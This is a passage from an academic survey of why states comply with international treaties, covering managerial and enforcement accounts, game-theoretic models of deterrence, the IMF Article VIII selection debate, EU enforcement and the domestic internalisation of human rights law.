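| **Governments want to protect the victims** | Victims detect it and their governments report it (trade) | A treaty organisation detects and reports it (IMF loans, nuclear weapons) |
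| **Governments do not, or only partly** | Victims detect it and campaign groups help report it (human rights) | Campaign groups detect and report it (many environmental treaties) |

An exporter that meets an illegal trade barrier soon notices the lost sales and can complain to its government, which can take the case to the World Trade Organization. A secret nuclear weapons programme does no visible harm until a test, but other governments are its potential victims, so they pay for detection through the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material at its sites.

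Victims of torture or unlawful detention know what happened to them, but the government that should speak for them is usually the one responsible. In Nigeria, two lawyers founded the Civil Liberties Organisation in 1987, and its staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons. The lawyers' report drew press attention and then brought in international human rights groups.

Environmental breaches are often harder to trace. A fisherman can see that the cod are disappearing without knowing whose fleet took them. Governments also have mixed motives, since they want other countries to cut pollution but may want to spare their own industries the cost. Campaign groups uncover some breaches, as when Greenpeace caught Russia dumping low-level nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. But these groups choose their targets, and may not have examined a country that they have never accused.

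Dai picked the cases to illustrate the theory across many fields, and they are not a statistical test. Still, one comparison suggests how to improve self-reporting. Governments have submitted more than 80 per cent of the reports due to the International Labour Organization in every year outside the Second World War. Workers' and employers' representatives sit on the relevant committee, and Dai argues that governments report more honestly when someone in the room can contradict them.

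### Good standing and acceptable compliance

*The New Sovereignty* (1995) argues that sovereignty has changed its meaning. In this account, a state once showed its sovereignty by acting alone, but now it must be a member in good standing of the organisations that run trade, finance, aviation and other common affairs. The book treats this need as the main pressure on states to comply. Gustafsson (2018) develops a similar idea in *Compliance and Membership Value in International Economic Law*. There, "membership value" includes reputation, a part in decisions and global standing, as well as whatever the agreement itself provides.

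Japan's decision to stop importing ivory in 1989 shows how the pressure works. The parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, had voted to ban the commercial ivory trade, but Japan had a legal right to exempt itself. The United States hinted at trade sanctions, and other parties suggested they would refuse Japan's offer to host their next meeting. Japan accepted the ban, and the head of its Environment Agency said he wanted to avoid isolation. When a state complies to keep a good standing that other governments can take away, its compliance is induced. The managerial account therefore relies on more outside pressure than its emphasis on help suggests.

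Chayes and Chayes do not expect perfect compliance. Drivers on American motorways go perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit on average, and the police, who aim to keep speeding within bounds, mostly leave them alone. Treaty partners also tolerate some violations. US presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet arms control violations but made no serious move to leave the treaties, because none of the violations threatened the basic bargain. The ivory ban received stricter treatment because an exemption for one large importer could have destroyed it.

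Chayes and Chayes say that the acceptable level of compliance emerges from politics. No formula sets it, so influential parties may tolerate breaches that others find harmful. An agreement can also fail even if compliance is acceptable, as when whale numbers collapsed under generous quotas.

### Non-compliance committees and the Paris Agreement

Many treaties now assign the managerial steps to a standing committee. Foster and Voigt (2024), in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties*, explain that these committees can take up a problem without a lawsuit, do not set parties against each other and usually cannot punish anyone. They are quicker and cheaper than courts and can step in before harm occurs, but their conclusions are not binding and need more follow-up. Foster and Voigt believe that the committees often work better than litigation, though this is an expert judgement rather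 than a measured comparison. Voigt has since become co-chair of the Paris Agreement's own committee (PAICC, 2026).

The Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee had one branch to help parties and another to enforce the rules. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept only the helping role. Each country chooses its own climate target, publishes it in a plan called a nationally determined contribution, and must report regularly on its progress. The Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC) deals with countries that fail to submit these plans or reports. It is designed to be "facilitative" and non-punitive.

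The climate secretariat tells the committee which documents are missing, and the committee asks the governments concerned to explain. A case ends when the document arrives. In the summer of 2025, 33 countries submitted overdue plans between two meetings, and PAICC (2025) reports that the committee treated those cases as resolved and had the secretariat notify the governments. The secretariat's account, *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (UNFCCC, 2025), adds that 63 countries had responded to questions about their plans. The committee published a list of their difficulties without naming the countries.

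Countries were supposed to submit new climate plans under the Paris Agreement by February 2025. Only 65 had done so by early that October, but 149 had by July 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The number that had met their reporting duties rose from 92 to 105 over the same period. Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that 45 countries still had no plan in July, and that twelve of them had ignored repeated questions from the agreement's compliance committee. The committee decided to invite the twelve to its September meeting. The agenda set aside time for consultations with individual countries and for systemic issues (PAICC, 2026).

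It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the committee, because there is no similar group of countries that didn't receive its letters. Some governments may have wanted to publish their plans in time for the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025, and others may have finished late. The duty is also shallow, because a country can meet it with an unambitious plan. In Dai's terms, the committee has an unusually easy detection problem, since anyone can see that a document is missing, whereas checking whether a country's emissions match its promises takes real effort.

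### What evidence could settle

Chayes and Chayes treat the claim that states usually comply as an assumption to be judged by its usefulness, not as a finding. They say the same of the realist view that states break promises whenever it suits them. Nobody can calculate an overall compliance rate that would decide between the two.

Their claims about the causes of breach are easier to test. A researcher could collect known breaches and count how many followed from unclear terms, lack of means or slow change. Chayes and Chayes did not do this. They base their claim that wilful violations are infrequent largely on general familiarity with foreign affairs. They also cite Robert Keohane, a political scientist who searched two hundred years of US foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases of inconvenient commitments. But such commitments may be rare because governments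 avoid making them, which is the objection Downs and colleagues raise about shallow agreements.

Oil tankers provide good evidence that better rules improve compliance. From 1954, a series of treaty rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water, but compliance was disappointing because discharges at sea were hard to monitor. In 1978 the parties required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the oil and water apart. Compliance came close to 100 per cent even though the tanks were expensive. This shows that the design of a rule matters, but not that help works better than pressure, because the new rule was also easier to check and therefore to enforce.

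Several of the successes in *On compliance* involved threats as well as talk. The radar and the ivory ban are two examples. In another, Japan agreed to halt whaling temporarily after the United States threatened trade sanctions. These cases fit an approach that combines management with enforcement at least as well as a purely managerial one. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg later found that this combination was effective in the European Union.

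### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

Outsiders who see only a missing report can't tell whether a government was unable or unwilling to comply, since it can give the same explanation in either case. Chayes and Chayes themselves attribute late reports to either weak administration or low priority at home. Low priority is a mild form of unwillingness, because the government could have done the work by postponing something else.

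One way to distinguish incapacity from unwillingness is to look at tasks that take almost no effort. A climate plan requires data, analysis and agreement among ministries, but an official can reply to the committee in an afternoon. A claim of incapacity is therefore more believable from one of the 63 governments that answered in 2025 than from one of the twelve that ignored repeated questions. Silence doesn't prove unwillingness, however, since a government in the middle of a civil war may not answer letters at all.

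Comparing a country with similar ones also helps to test a claim of incapacity. If several neighbours with the same income and equally small ministries have submitted their plans, its government needs to explain more specifically why it could not. The Paris committee lists difficulties without naming the countries, which may encourage governments to be frank but prevents outsiders from making this comparison.

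An offer of help can provide further evidence of why countries fail to comply. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 countries miss a reporting deadline, 70 because they lack capacity and 30 because they are unwilling, and the committee offers all of them assistance. Four in five of the countries that lack capacity then submit their reports, but only one in five of the unwilling do. Of the 38 countries that still have not reported, 14 lack capacity and 24 are unwilling. The unwilling share has risen from 30 to 63 per cent, so a penalty would be better targeted than before, although it would still punish 14 countries that could not comply. The method works less well if unwilling governments accept the money and submit a token report.

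If a state's compliance suddenly improves under threat, that suggests it had been unwilling to comply rather than unable. Mauritania, for example, found its missing data once its funding was at risk. It is harder to tell why a state fails to improve, because a threat cannot help a government that has no data to send.

A different test for claims of ambiguity is whether a party would accept its own reading of the rule if another party relied on it. When the Reagan administration tested parts of a missile defence system, a legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each test against classified rules and found it consistent with the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms if it could not observe the features that made them lawful.

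These checks take time, and a government that never meant to comply can use each round of questions and assistance to delay. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted for years. The Paris committee cannot penalize a government that still submits nothing after being questioned, helped and given more time.

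## The enforcement account: demanding agreements and the problem of selection

According to the enforcement account, states keep a demanding agreement only if others can detect and punish a breach. Downs and colleagues set out this view in reply to managerial scholars such as Chayes and Chayes. They agree with these scholars that states usually keep their treaties and that penalties have played little part in this. But they argue that nobody can tell from this record whether states would keep demanding treaties, because governments have signed so few of them.

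They illustrate the mistake with an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either place. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. She cannot tell what effect the cuts had unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

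Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states would keep any treaty without penalties, or that they sign only treaties that don't need them.

### How much arms control and trade agreements required

To decide between these readings, Downs and colleagues looked at the depth of well-known agreements with few enforcement provisions. Their main examples are US arms control agreements since 1945. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it let each side put several warheads on more of its missiles. Under its terms, the number of nuclear weapons could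 grow by 50 to 70 per cent by 1985.

Some later agreements were much deeper. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Neither treaty had provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that these look like counterexamples, but reply that the cuts seem deep only compared with what the Soviet Union would have done, and that the Soviet political system no longer existed. This reply fits START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, better than the INF Treaty, signed in 1987. The INF Treaty therefore remains a fairly strong case of deep cooperation without formal penalties.

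Trade rules became stricter over several decades, so one can check whether enforcement grew with them. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 lowered trade barriers substantially. They also set time limits for disputes and made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this protection against cheating. The timing fits their argument but doesn't prove it, since governments might have accepted the same commitments with weaker enforcement.

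They also looked at why states break agreements. They expected selection to distort this evidence less, because agreements that states are tempted to break should produce most of the breaches even if such agreements are rare. The Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s, which limited the size of warships, was unusually ambitious, and several parties cheated. It allowed aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The treaty left "naval base" undefined, so some disputes over fortifications were about its meaning, but that ambiguity does not explain the oversized ships.

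Members of GATT broke its rules mainly to satisfy domestic industries. The European Community subsidised oilseed producers, Japan restricted imports of beef and citrus fruit, and the United States limited imports of sugar. All of them had the administrative capacity to stop. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT.

Even the oil tanker case, which managerial scholars cite as a success, involved a substantial penalty. After the rules changed in 1978, a port could detain a tanker that lacked the required certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues offer such cases as counterexamples to the view that enforcement hardly matters, but do not claim that they are typical.

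### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Some agreements need no enforcement. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives examples that include rules for bank transfers between countries and for emergencies at sea. A government may prefer one set of rules to another, but once other governments have adopted a common procedure, it gains nothing by using a different one.

Enforcement becomes necessary when a party can gain by cheating while the others comply. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries share a cod stock and agree to limit their catches. In any year, each country receives one of these payoffs:

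- T, the temptation payoff, if it overfishes while the other keeps to the limit
- R, the reward for cooperation, if both keep to the limit
- P, the punishment payoff, if both overfish

T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and a country that keeps to the limit while the other overfishes receives less than P. In a single year, whatever one country does, the other does better by overfishing, so both overfish and receive P, although both would prefer R.

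The countries can escape this result if they expect to meet again. Suppose each keeps to the limit until the other cheats, and then overfishes for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of benefit next year. A patient government has a δ close to 1, while one that expects to lose office soon may have a much lower δ. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

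Cheating brings T this year and P in every later year, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

The country keeps the agreement if the value of keeping it is at least as large as the value of cheating. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging this gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. The table applies the formula to a shallow and a deep agreement, using invented payoffs. It also shows what happens at δ = 0.8 if the punishment is temporary and both countries then return to the limit. Each year of punishment lowers the cheater's payoff by R − P, discounted by how far in the future that year is.

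| | Shallow agreement | Deep agreement |
|---|---|---|
| T, R, P | 4, 3, 1 | 12, 6, 1 |
| Lowest δ at which endless punishment works | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 |
| Gain from cheating once (T − R) | 1 | 6 |
| Loss from one year of punishment at δ = 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| Loss from two years of punishment at δ = 0.8 | 1.6 + 1.28 = 2.88 | 4 + 3.2 = 7.2 |

One year of punishment deters cheating on the shallow agreement, because the cheater gains 1 and loses 1.6. It fails for the deep agreement, where the cheater gains 6 and loses 4. A second year raises the loss to 7.2, which exceeds the gain.

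The deep agreement is better for both countries, since each receives 6 a year instead of 3. It needs more enforcement because the temptation has grown faster than the reward. If T were 8 instead of 12, the lowest workable δ would be 2/7, or about 0.29, and the deep agreement would be easier to sustain than the shallow one. The argument from depth therefore assumes that temptation grows faster than reward as agreements deepen, which may be true of only some problems.

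Downs and colleagues make this assumption in a model of two countries that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without a treaty. With δ at 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. The necessary punishment lengthens quickly as the cuts get larger, and even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the equations chosen for the model, so they illustrate the relationship and do not predict actual tariffs.

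The punishment has to outweigh the cheater's gain, which may be larger or smaller than the victim's loss. It can also take a different form from the offence. Downs points out that governments can respond to overfishing with a fine or by halting talks on another subject. This matters for pollution, where polluting in return would be a poor threat. But punishment often hurts the country that imposes it. In the deep agreement, the victim, like the cheater, receives 1 instead of 6 in each year of punishment. The victim may therefore be tempted to forgive the cheater, and a cheater that expects forgiveness will not be deterred.

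Poor detection weakens the threat further. If the victim notices only half of all breaches, a cheater on the shallow agreement loses an average of 0.8 from one year of punishment, which is less than the 1 it gains. The victim then has to improve its monitoring or punish for longer. Monitoring does not deter cheating if nobody acts on what it reveals. American officials knew of some Japanese breaches of the Washington treaty, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding.

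### How strong the argument from depth is

If the enforcement account is right, deep agreements should have stronger enforcement than shallow ones. In a set of environmental agreements, Downs found a strong correlation between depth and strength of enforcement (0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect correlation). However, this does not prove that penalties keep states to the targets, because governments that care a great deal about a problem may write both strict targets and strict penalties.

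Downs also defines enforcement broadly, as any threat that offsets the gain from a breach, including unwritten threats such as withholding a loan or excluding a country from other agreements. This definition is reasonable, because a government will fear such a threat even if the treaty doesn't mention it. But it makes the account harder to refute, since a researcher who finds a deep agreement without written penalties can usually think of some unwritten threat that might have supported it.

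Downs and colleagues concede two points that narrow the disagreement. They admit that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are rare in the areas that treaties regulate, and that researchers cannot easily observe which game governments are playing. They also think that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

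Governments may avoid agreeing on harsher penalties because their leaders know that a powerful industry could one day demand protection, perhaps in a recession, and that they will want to give way. They would therefore prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when the pressure is greatest. One solution is to admit only states that will seldom need to cheat, so that the members can set and enforce a higher standard. But this makes the good record of such agreements harder to interpret, because the members might have behaved well without the agreement.

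### Article VIII: does the treaty constrain states or select them?

An agreement can appear to cause behaviour that its members would have shown anyway, which is called a selection effect. The best-known dispute about this effect in this field concerns Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A government that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign loans. For example, it must let importers obtain the dollars they owe foreign suppliers. IMF members can delay accepting this duty indefinitely, but they cannot withdraw once they have accepted it. Researchers can therefore compare members that have accepted it with those that have not.

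Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that the legal commitment itself changes what governments do. She first examined why governments make that commitment, using data on 133 countries, 77 of which accepted Article VIII during the study period. After she controlled for economic conditions, each ten-point rise in the share of countries in a region that had accepted increased a government's rate of acceptance by about 31 per cent.

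She then examined 691 yearly observations, from 1982 to 1995, of countries already bound by Article VIII. Governments were more likely to break the rule when others in their region were breaking it, and less likely when they had a good reputation for the rule of law at home. Countries borrowing from the IMF were more likely to impose restrictions, which suggests that the IMF was not using its loans to enforce the rule. Countries with better bureaucracies were also more likely to impose them, other things being equal, so weak administration does not seem to explain the breaches.

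To isolate the effect of commitment, Simmons also compared countries that had accepted Article VIII with those that had not. After controlling for other factors, she found that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict payments.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which covered up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries bound by Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 per cent (1,326 of 1,746) for the others. But von Stein doubted that the treaty had caused the difference, because the IMF usually pressed members to remove their restrictions before encouraging them to accept Article VIII.

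An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose 50 governments favour open markets and restrict payments in 20 per cent of years, and another 50 do not and restrict them in 80 per cent. Of the governments that favour open markets, 40 accept a treaty, as do 10 of the others, but accepting it changes no government's behaviour. The members then restrict payments in 32 per cent of years and the non-members in 68 per cent. A researcher comparing the two groups could conclude that the treaty reduced restrictions by 36 percentage points, when it had no effect.

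A researcher who could measure each government's attitude to open markets could correct for this. Von Stein objects that such attitudes are largely unobservable, so ordinary statistical controls miss them. She found signs of the problem in when countries removed their restrictions. Among countries that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell sharply about four years before acceptance, from 70 to 31 per cent. After controlling for economic conditions, she found that their behaviour in those four years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries already bound.

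Governments might have removed their restrictions early because they planned to accept Article VIII and wanted a good reputation when they did. In that case, the treaty would have influenced them before they joined. Von Stein considers this possibility but thinks selection more likely. Countries behaved best in the year of acceptance and somewhat worse afterwards, which is hard to explain if they were trying to build a reputation. Those that eventually accepted had also been less restrictive than the rest long before acceptance.

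To estimate the treaty's own effect, von Stein used a statistical model with three linked equations. One predicts which countries accept Article VIII. The other two predict which countries restrict payments, one for countries that accepted and one for countries that did not. The model allows the unmeasured causes of acceptance to be correlated with the unmeasured causes of restriction. For countries that had accepted, the estimated correlation was −0.53, so the unmeasured factors that led them to accept also made them less likely to restrict payments. For the others it was −0.34, which was not statistically significant. She concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments once the factors that led them to make it were taken into account.

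Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection bias is a real problem but rejected both the conclusion and the method, arguing that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. If, in the invented example, acceptance also reduced each member's rate of restriction by 10 percentage points, members would restrict payments in 22 per cent of years instead of 32. Most of the gap between members and non-members would still come from selection, but the treaty would account for some of it.

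They also objected that von Stein's model relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes are distributed. In their view, the two sets of results differ mainly because of choices in building the statistical models, and selection explains little of the difference. They used matching, which compares countries that accepted Article VIII with similar countries that did not, because its results depend less on those choices. The effects they found were close to Simmons's original estimates.

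Matching, however, can only pair countries on characteristics that someone has measured. If two countries have the same growth rate and reserves but only one has a finance minister committed to open markets, matching will treat them as alike. Von Stein's model is designed to account for such unmeasured differences, but it needs assumptions that nobody can fully check.

Both sides agreed that a simple comparison of members with non-members overstates a treaty's effect. They did not settle how much of the difference remains after accounting for selection. In her 2010 review, Simmons called the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect". Article VIII is also a favourable case for research because it has a clear rule and published data for many countries over three decades, so estimates for treaties with vaguer duties or fewer parties deserve even more caution.

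### Reputation as a substitute for punishment

The IMF rarely punished breaches of Article VIII, so Simmons needed another explanation for why governments would fear breaking it. She argued that investors and traders prefer to do business where governments keep their promises, and that a public legal commitment makes a broken promise easier to see. Those who take their business elsewhere penalise the government without having to coordinate. A government that complies because it fears losing this business is responding to pressure from outsiders, so its compliance is induced.

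Reputation can make up for punishment that is too weak. In the deep fishing agreement, a country gains 6 by cheating and loses 4 in one year of punishment. If a country that cheats also loses future agreements with other countries, and those agreements are worth more than 2 in today's terms, one year of punishment is enough to deter cheating.

A treaty may put more of a state's reputation at risk than other kinds of agreement do. Simmons cites the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, who holds that a state stakes its whole reputation for keeping its word when it signs a treaty. On this view, breaking a treaty shows a government's attitude to law in general as well as to the particular rule. The argument holds only if other governments and investors take a legal promise more seriously than a political one. Tomz's survey experiments suggest that the public does, but they do not show that governments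 and investors act on the difference.

Downs and Michael Jones are less confident that a bad reputation in one field spreads to others. A country that cheats on its cod quota may still be a dependable military ally, and its allies probably know this. If other governments trust it less only on fishing, it may lose future agreements worth 0.5 instead of 2, and still gain from cheating. Downs and Jones also expect reputation to matter less when conduct is hard to observe, or when states have few future dealings with each other or value them little.

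A government may also care about several reputations. A government that protects its farmers in breach of a trade agreement looks unreliable abroad but responsive to its voters. Outsiders may also be slow to act on what they know. Guzman recognises that shunning a state is a form of punishment like any other, so each government may hope that others will take on the burden.

Simmons identifies another limit of reputation in the case of Article VIII. When many countries break a rule at once, investors learn little about any one of them, since even a reliable government may have had no good alternative. Punishing all of them would also be expensive. During the financial turmoil of 1996–97, several countries with otherwise good records, including Singapore and Korea, imposed restrictions. Reputation may therefore give the least protection in a general crisis, when the most governments want to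 break the rule.

### Help and penalties in the European Union

Both accounts can be partly right. Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, studied how the European Union (EU) makes its member states follow its rules and found that help and penalties worked best together. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, starts by helping states comply. It provides money for regions and environmental projects, gives new members extra time and publishes guidance on unclear rules. It also monitors them, relying heavily on complaints from citizens and companies.

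If the Commission suspects a breach, it first talks to the government informally, which clears up misunderstandings. It then sends a formal notice and, if this fails, a detailed legal statement called a reasoned opinion. If the breach is still unresolved, it can take the case to the European Court of Justice, which rules for the Commission about 90 per cent of the time. Since 1993, the Court has also been able to fine a state that ignores its judgment. The number of cases falls steeply over these stages.

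| Stage, twelve member states, 1978–2000 | Cases | Share of formal notices |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | 15,577 | 100% |
| Reasoned opinion | 5,900 | 38% |
| Referral to the Court | 1,737 | 11% |

Fines were rarer still. From 1997 to 2000, the Commission proposed them in 21 cases, at up to 264,000 euros a day, and the Court had to impose only one, over a waste dump in Crete. The small number of fines does not show whether the threat worked, but comparing compliance before and after fines became possible in 1993 helps. Before then, the Court could already interpret the law and declare a state in breach, yet governments ignored a growing number of its judgments. Afterward, they began to comply with old judgments, including an eleven-year-old one against France.

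Tallberg found that some states broke EU rules because they were unwilling to comply, and others because they were unable to. The EU modelled its air pollution rules on German law, so Germany had little to change, but Spain faced high costs and refused to put the rules into effect. Finland's central government could not legislate on some matters for the self-governing Åland Islands, which delayed compliance. After Finland found a way round this problem, the number of proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Fines would have given Spain a reason to comply, but Finland first had to solve its constitutional problem.

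These figures are an imperfect measure of success because they count only detected breaches, and because a closed case may reflect a compromise instead of full compliance. Selection may also explain part of the good record, since countries choose to apply to the EU and existing members decide whether to admit them.

Other agreements may also be unable to copy much of the EU's system. In most of them, a government that suspects a breach has to bring the case itself and risks retaliation if it does. Tallberg reports that governments started about 30 cases a year under the WTO, while the Commission opened more than 800. In the EU, individuals can also enforce many of the rules in national courts and, since the 1990s, claim compensation from a government that breaks them.

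The WTO's penalties are weaker too, because they are meant to compensate the injured country rather than deter violations. When the EU lost a dispute over its ban on hormone-treated beef, it accepted retaliation from its trading partners and kept the ban. It complied with neither the trade rule nor the ruling, even though the WTO has far stronger enforcement than most treaties.

Other evidence suggests that combining help with penalties can work outside the EU, if less reliably. Under the Montreal Protocol, assistance resolved most problems, but the threat to withhold money mattered in difficult cases, such as Russia's. The European Court of Human Rights has also become more effective by hearing complaints from individuals. Tallberg nevertheless thinks other organisations are unlikely to reproduce the EU's system, which took decades to develop and required governments to give up control over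 enforcement, something most have been unwilling to do. Under almost any treaty, governments can offer help before threatening penalties, but the threat will be weaker if the accused government can block the decision or ignore it without serious consequences.

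## Domestic internalisation: how an international rule takes root at home

Threats from other countries are an especially weak way to enforce human rights treaties. If one country raises its tariffs, another can raise its own in reply, but no government abuses its own citizens to punish a foreign government for doing the same. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, adds that foreign governments seldom want to take on the burden of enforcement and tend to press countries they can offend without much consequence. In 2000, the 125 countries with human rights clauses in their preferential trade agreements had an average economic output of about $102 billion, compared with $469 billion for the 44 countries without such clauses. If human rights treaties change what governments do, she argues, the change comes mainly from politics inside the countries that ratify them.

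### Legal, political, bureaucratic and social forms

Domestic internalisation takes a legal form when a legislature, court or executive makes the international rule part of domestic law. In the Netherlands, ratification alone makes a treaty part of domestic law, and a statute that conflicts with a treaty is void. In many common-law countries, judges can apply a treaty only after parliament passes a statute implementing it. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but declared that Articles 1 to 27 were not "self-executing", which makes it harder for people to rely on them in American courts.

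In political internalisation, a country's leaders accept the rule and argue for it as government policy. In bureaucratic internalisation, officials build it into manuals, training and legal reviews. In social internalisation, the public regards the rule as so obviously right that most people follow it without being told.

One form can exist without the others. A country may have a statute against torture that its police officers have never read. The order also varies. *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (Koh 1999) gives two examples. The United States helped draft the 1948 Genocide Convention but did not ratify and implement it until 1988, long after Americans had accepted that genocide was wrong. Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in the early 1950s. Its judges absorbed parts of the Convention case by case, and Parliament wrote it into British law only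 in 1998, after the Labour Party had promised to do so.

### Koh's sequence

Koh describes a sequence of interaction, interpretation and internalisation, which he expects to end in obedience, meaning that the rule is followed out of conviction. Private individuals and organisations take part as well as governments. The table follows his account of how the ban on torture entered American law.

| Stage | Who acts | What happened |
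|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Victims, campaigners, lawyers or governments take a dispute to a body that can state the law | Human rights lawyers sued a Paraguayan official in a US court on behalf of Paraguayan victims |
| Interpretation | A court, legislature or treaty body states what the rule requires | In 1980 an appeals court allowed the suit under the Alien Tort Statute, an eighteenth-century law, and later courts held that torture violated US law too |
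| Internalisation | Legislators, ministers and government lawyers put that reading into law and procedure | Congress passed the Torture Victim Protection Act in 1992, and the work on it helped to persuade sceptical officials to accept the UN Convention against Torture |

The campaign against landmines involved more people. At the end of 1991, activists met in Washington and decided to found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Koh calls such people norm entrepreneurs. They won the support of US senator Patrick Leahy, and in 1992 Congress banned American exports of landmines for a year. The campaigners then grew frustrated with slow UN talks and joined sympathetic governments in separate negotiations, which Canada's foreign minister supported. More than 120 countries signed the resulting ban on anti-personnel mines.

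The United States refused to sign at first, but promised to stop using these mines outside Korea by 2003 and to join the treaty by 2006. Koh thought it might obey the treaty within a decade, but it had not signed by 2006.

Koh expects a rule to become harder to break once it reaches the bureaucracy. Checking policy against it becomes part of legal advisers' jobs, and departments write procedures that assume it. The same rule may also serve several purposes. For example, if the United States claims a twelve-mile territorial sea, it also has to use that limit when it deals with refugees in boats. An official who wants to depart from the rule in one area must then disrupt policies in others.

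The theory describes how a rule can enter a country better than it predicts when one will. Koh concedes that the process works only sporadically and cites Cambodia, Bosnia and Rwanda as spectacular failures. The successes he cites may also have had other causes. He and his students sued the US government for returning Haitian refugees to Haiti, and the Supreme Court ruled against them. International bodies condemned the policy, the Congressional Black Caucus and other groups campaigned against it, and the government changed it in 1994. Koh sees this as movement towards compliance with the Refugee Convention, but a president who wanted to satisfy these domestic groups might have done the same without the convention.

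Monica Hakimi describes the general form of this objection in a review of a later book by Koh. For realists, she explains, a state may stop complying once it no longer has independent reasons to comply. To answer them, a theory of internalisation has to identify something that people at home can do better with a treaty than without it.

### How ratification changes the agenda

Simmons identifies three such uses: setting the political agenda, going to court and organising campaigns. Even a sympathetic government may never get round to a reform, such as banning the use of child soldiers, because it has more urgent bills to pass. Once diplomats have negotiated a treaty on the subject, the government has to decide whether to join. Nobody would have noticed its silence before the negotiations, but now critics can present it as opposition.

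Ratification can also help a divided legislature settle on one reform. Suppose that three equal factions all want a law on child soldiers but disagree over bills A, B and C. One faction ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two factions then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever bill comes up, a majority would rather have a different one. A treaty gives the executive a single text to put to a vote against the existing law.

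Simmons expects this effect to be largest where the executive otherwise has little power to introduce legislation, as in many presidential systems. It occurs only where the government already leans towards the reform, and a new law may still go unenforced.

### Courts

People can use a ratified treaty in court if it has direct effect or if the legislature has implemented it. Russia's highest judges told lower courts to apply the civil rights treaty over domestic statutes when prisoners challenged their detention. In 1993, India ratified a treaty that required it to end discrimination against women in family and other personal laws. The next year, campaigners asked India's Supreme Court to make the government explain how it was doing so.

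A court can also force a government to be open about what it wants. Israel's Supreme Court held that interrogators who used moderate physical pressure were breaking the Convention against Torture, but left parliament free to authorise the practice by statute, which legislators would have had to vote for in public.

Litigation needs judges whom the government does not control, and victims who know their rights and can find a lawyer. It may also matter less than lawyers suppose. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argues that court victories contributed only marginally to the American civil rights movement, which was succeeding anyway. Robert Glennon, in his history of the Montgomery bus boycott, concludes instead that a win in court gave the protesters a "shot of adrenaline" and helped them keep their gains. If Glennon is right, counting judgments and checking whether officials obeyed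 them would miss part of litigation's effect.

### Campaigns and the countries in between

Simmons argues that people protest and campaign for a right when the value they place on it, multiplied by their chance of winning it, justifies the effort. Ratification can raise both the value and the chance. A woman who learns that her government has promised equal treatment may begin to see unequal pay as a wrong rather than a custom. Her chance of success also rises because, in Swaine's (2010) summary of the argument, ratification commits the government to her aim in advance, or at least inclines it that way.

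The table gives invented values before and after ratification. Organising costs 2 in every country.

| | Stable autocracy | Between the two | Stable democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of winning the right | 10 → 11 | 6 → 7 | 1 → 1.2 |
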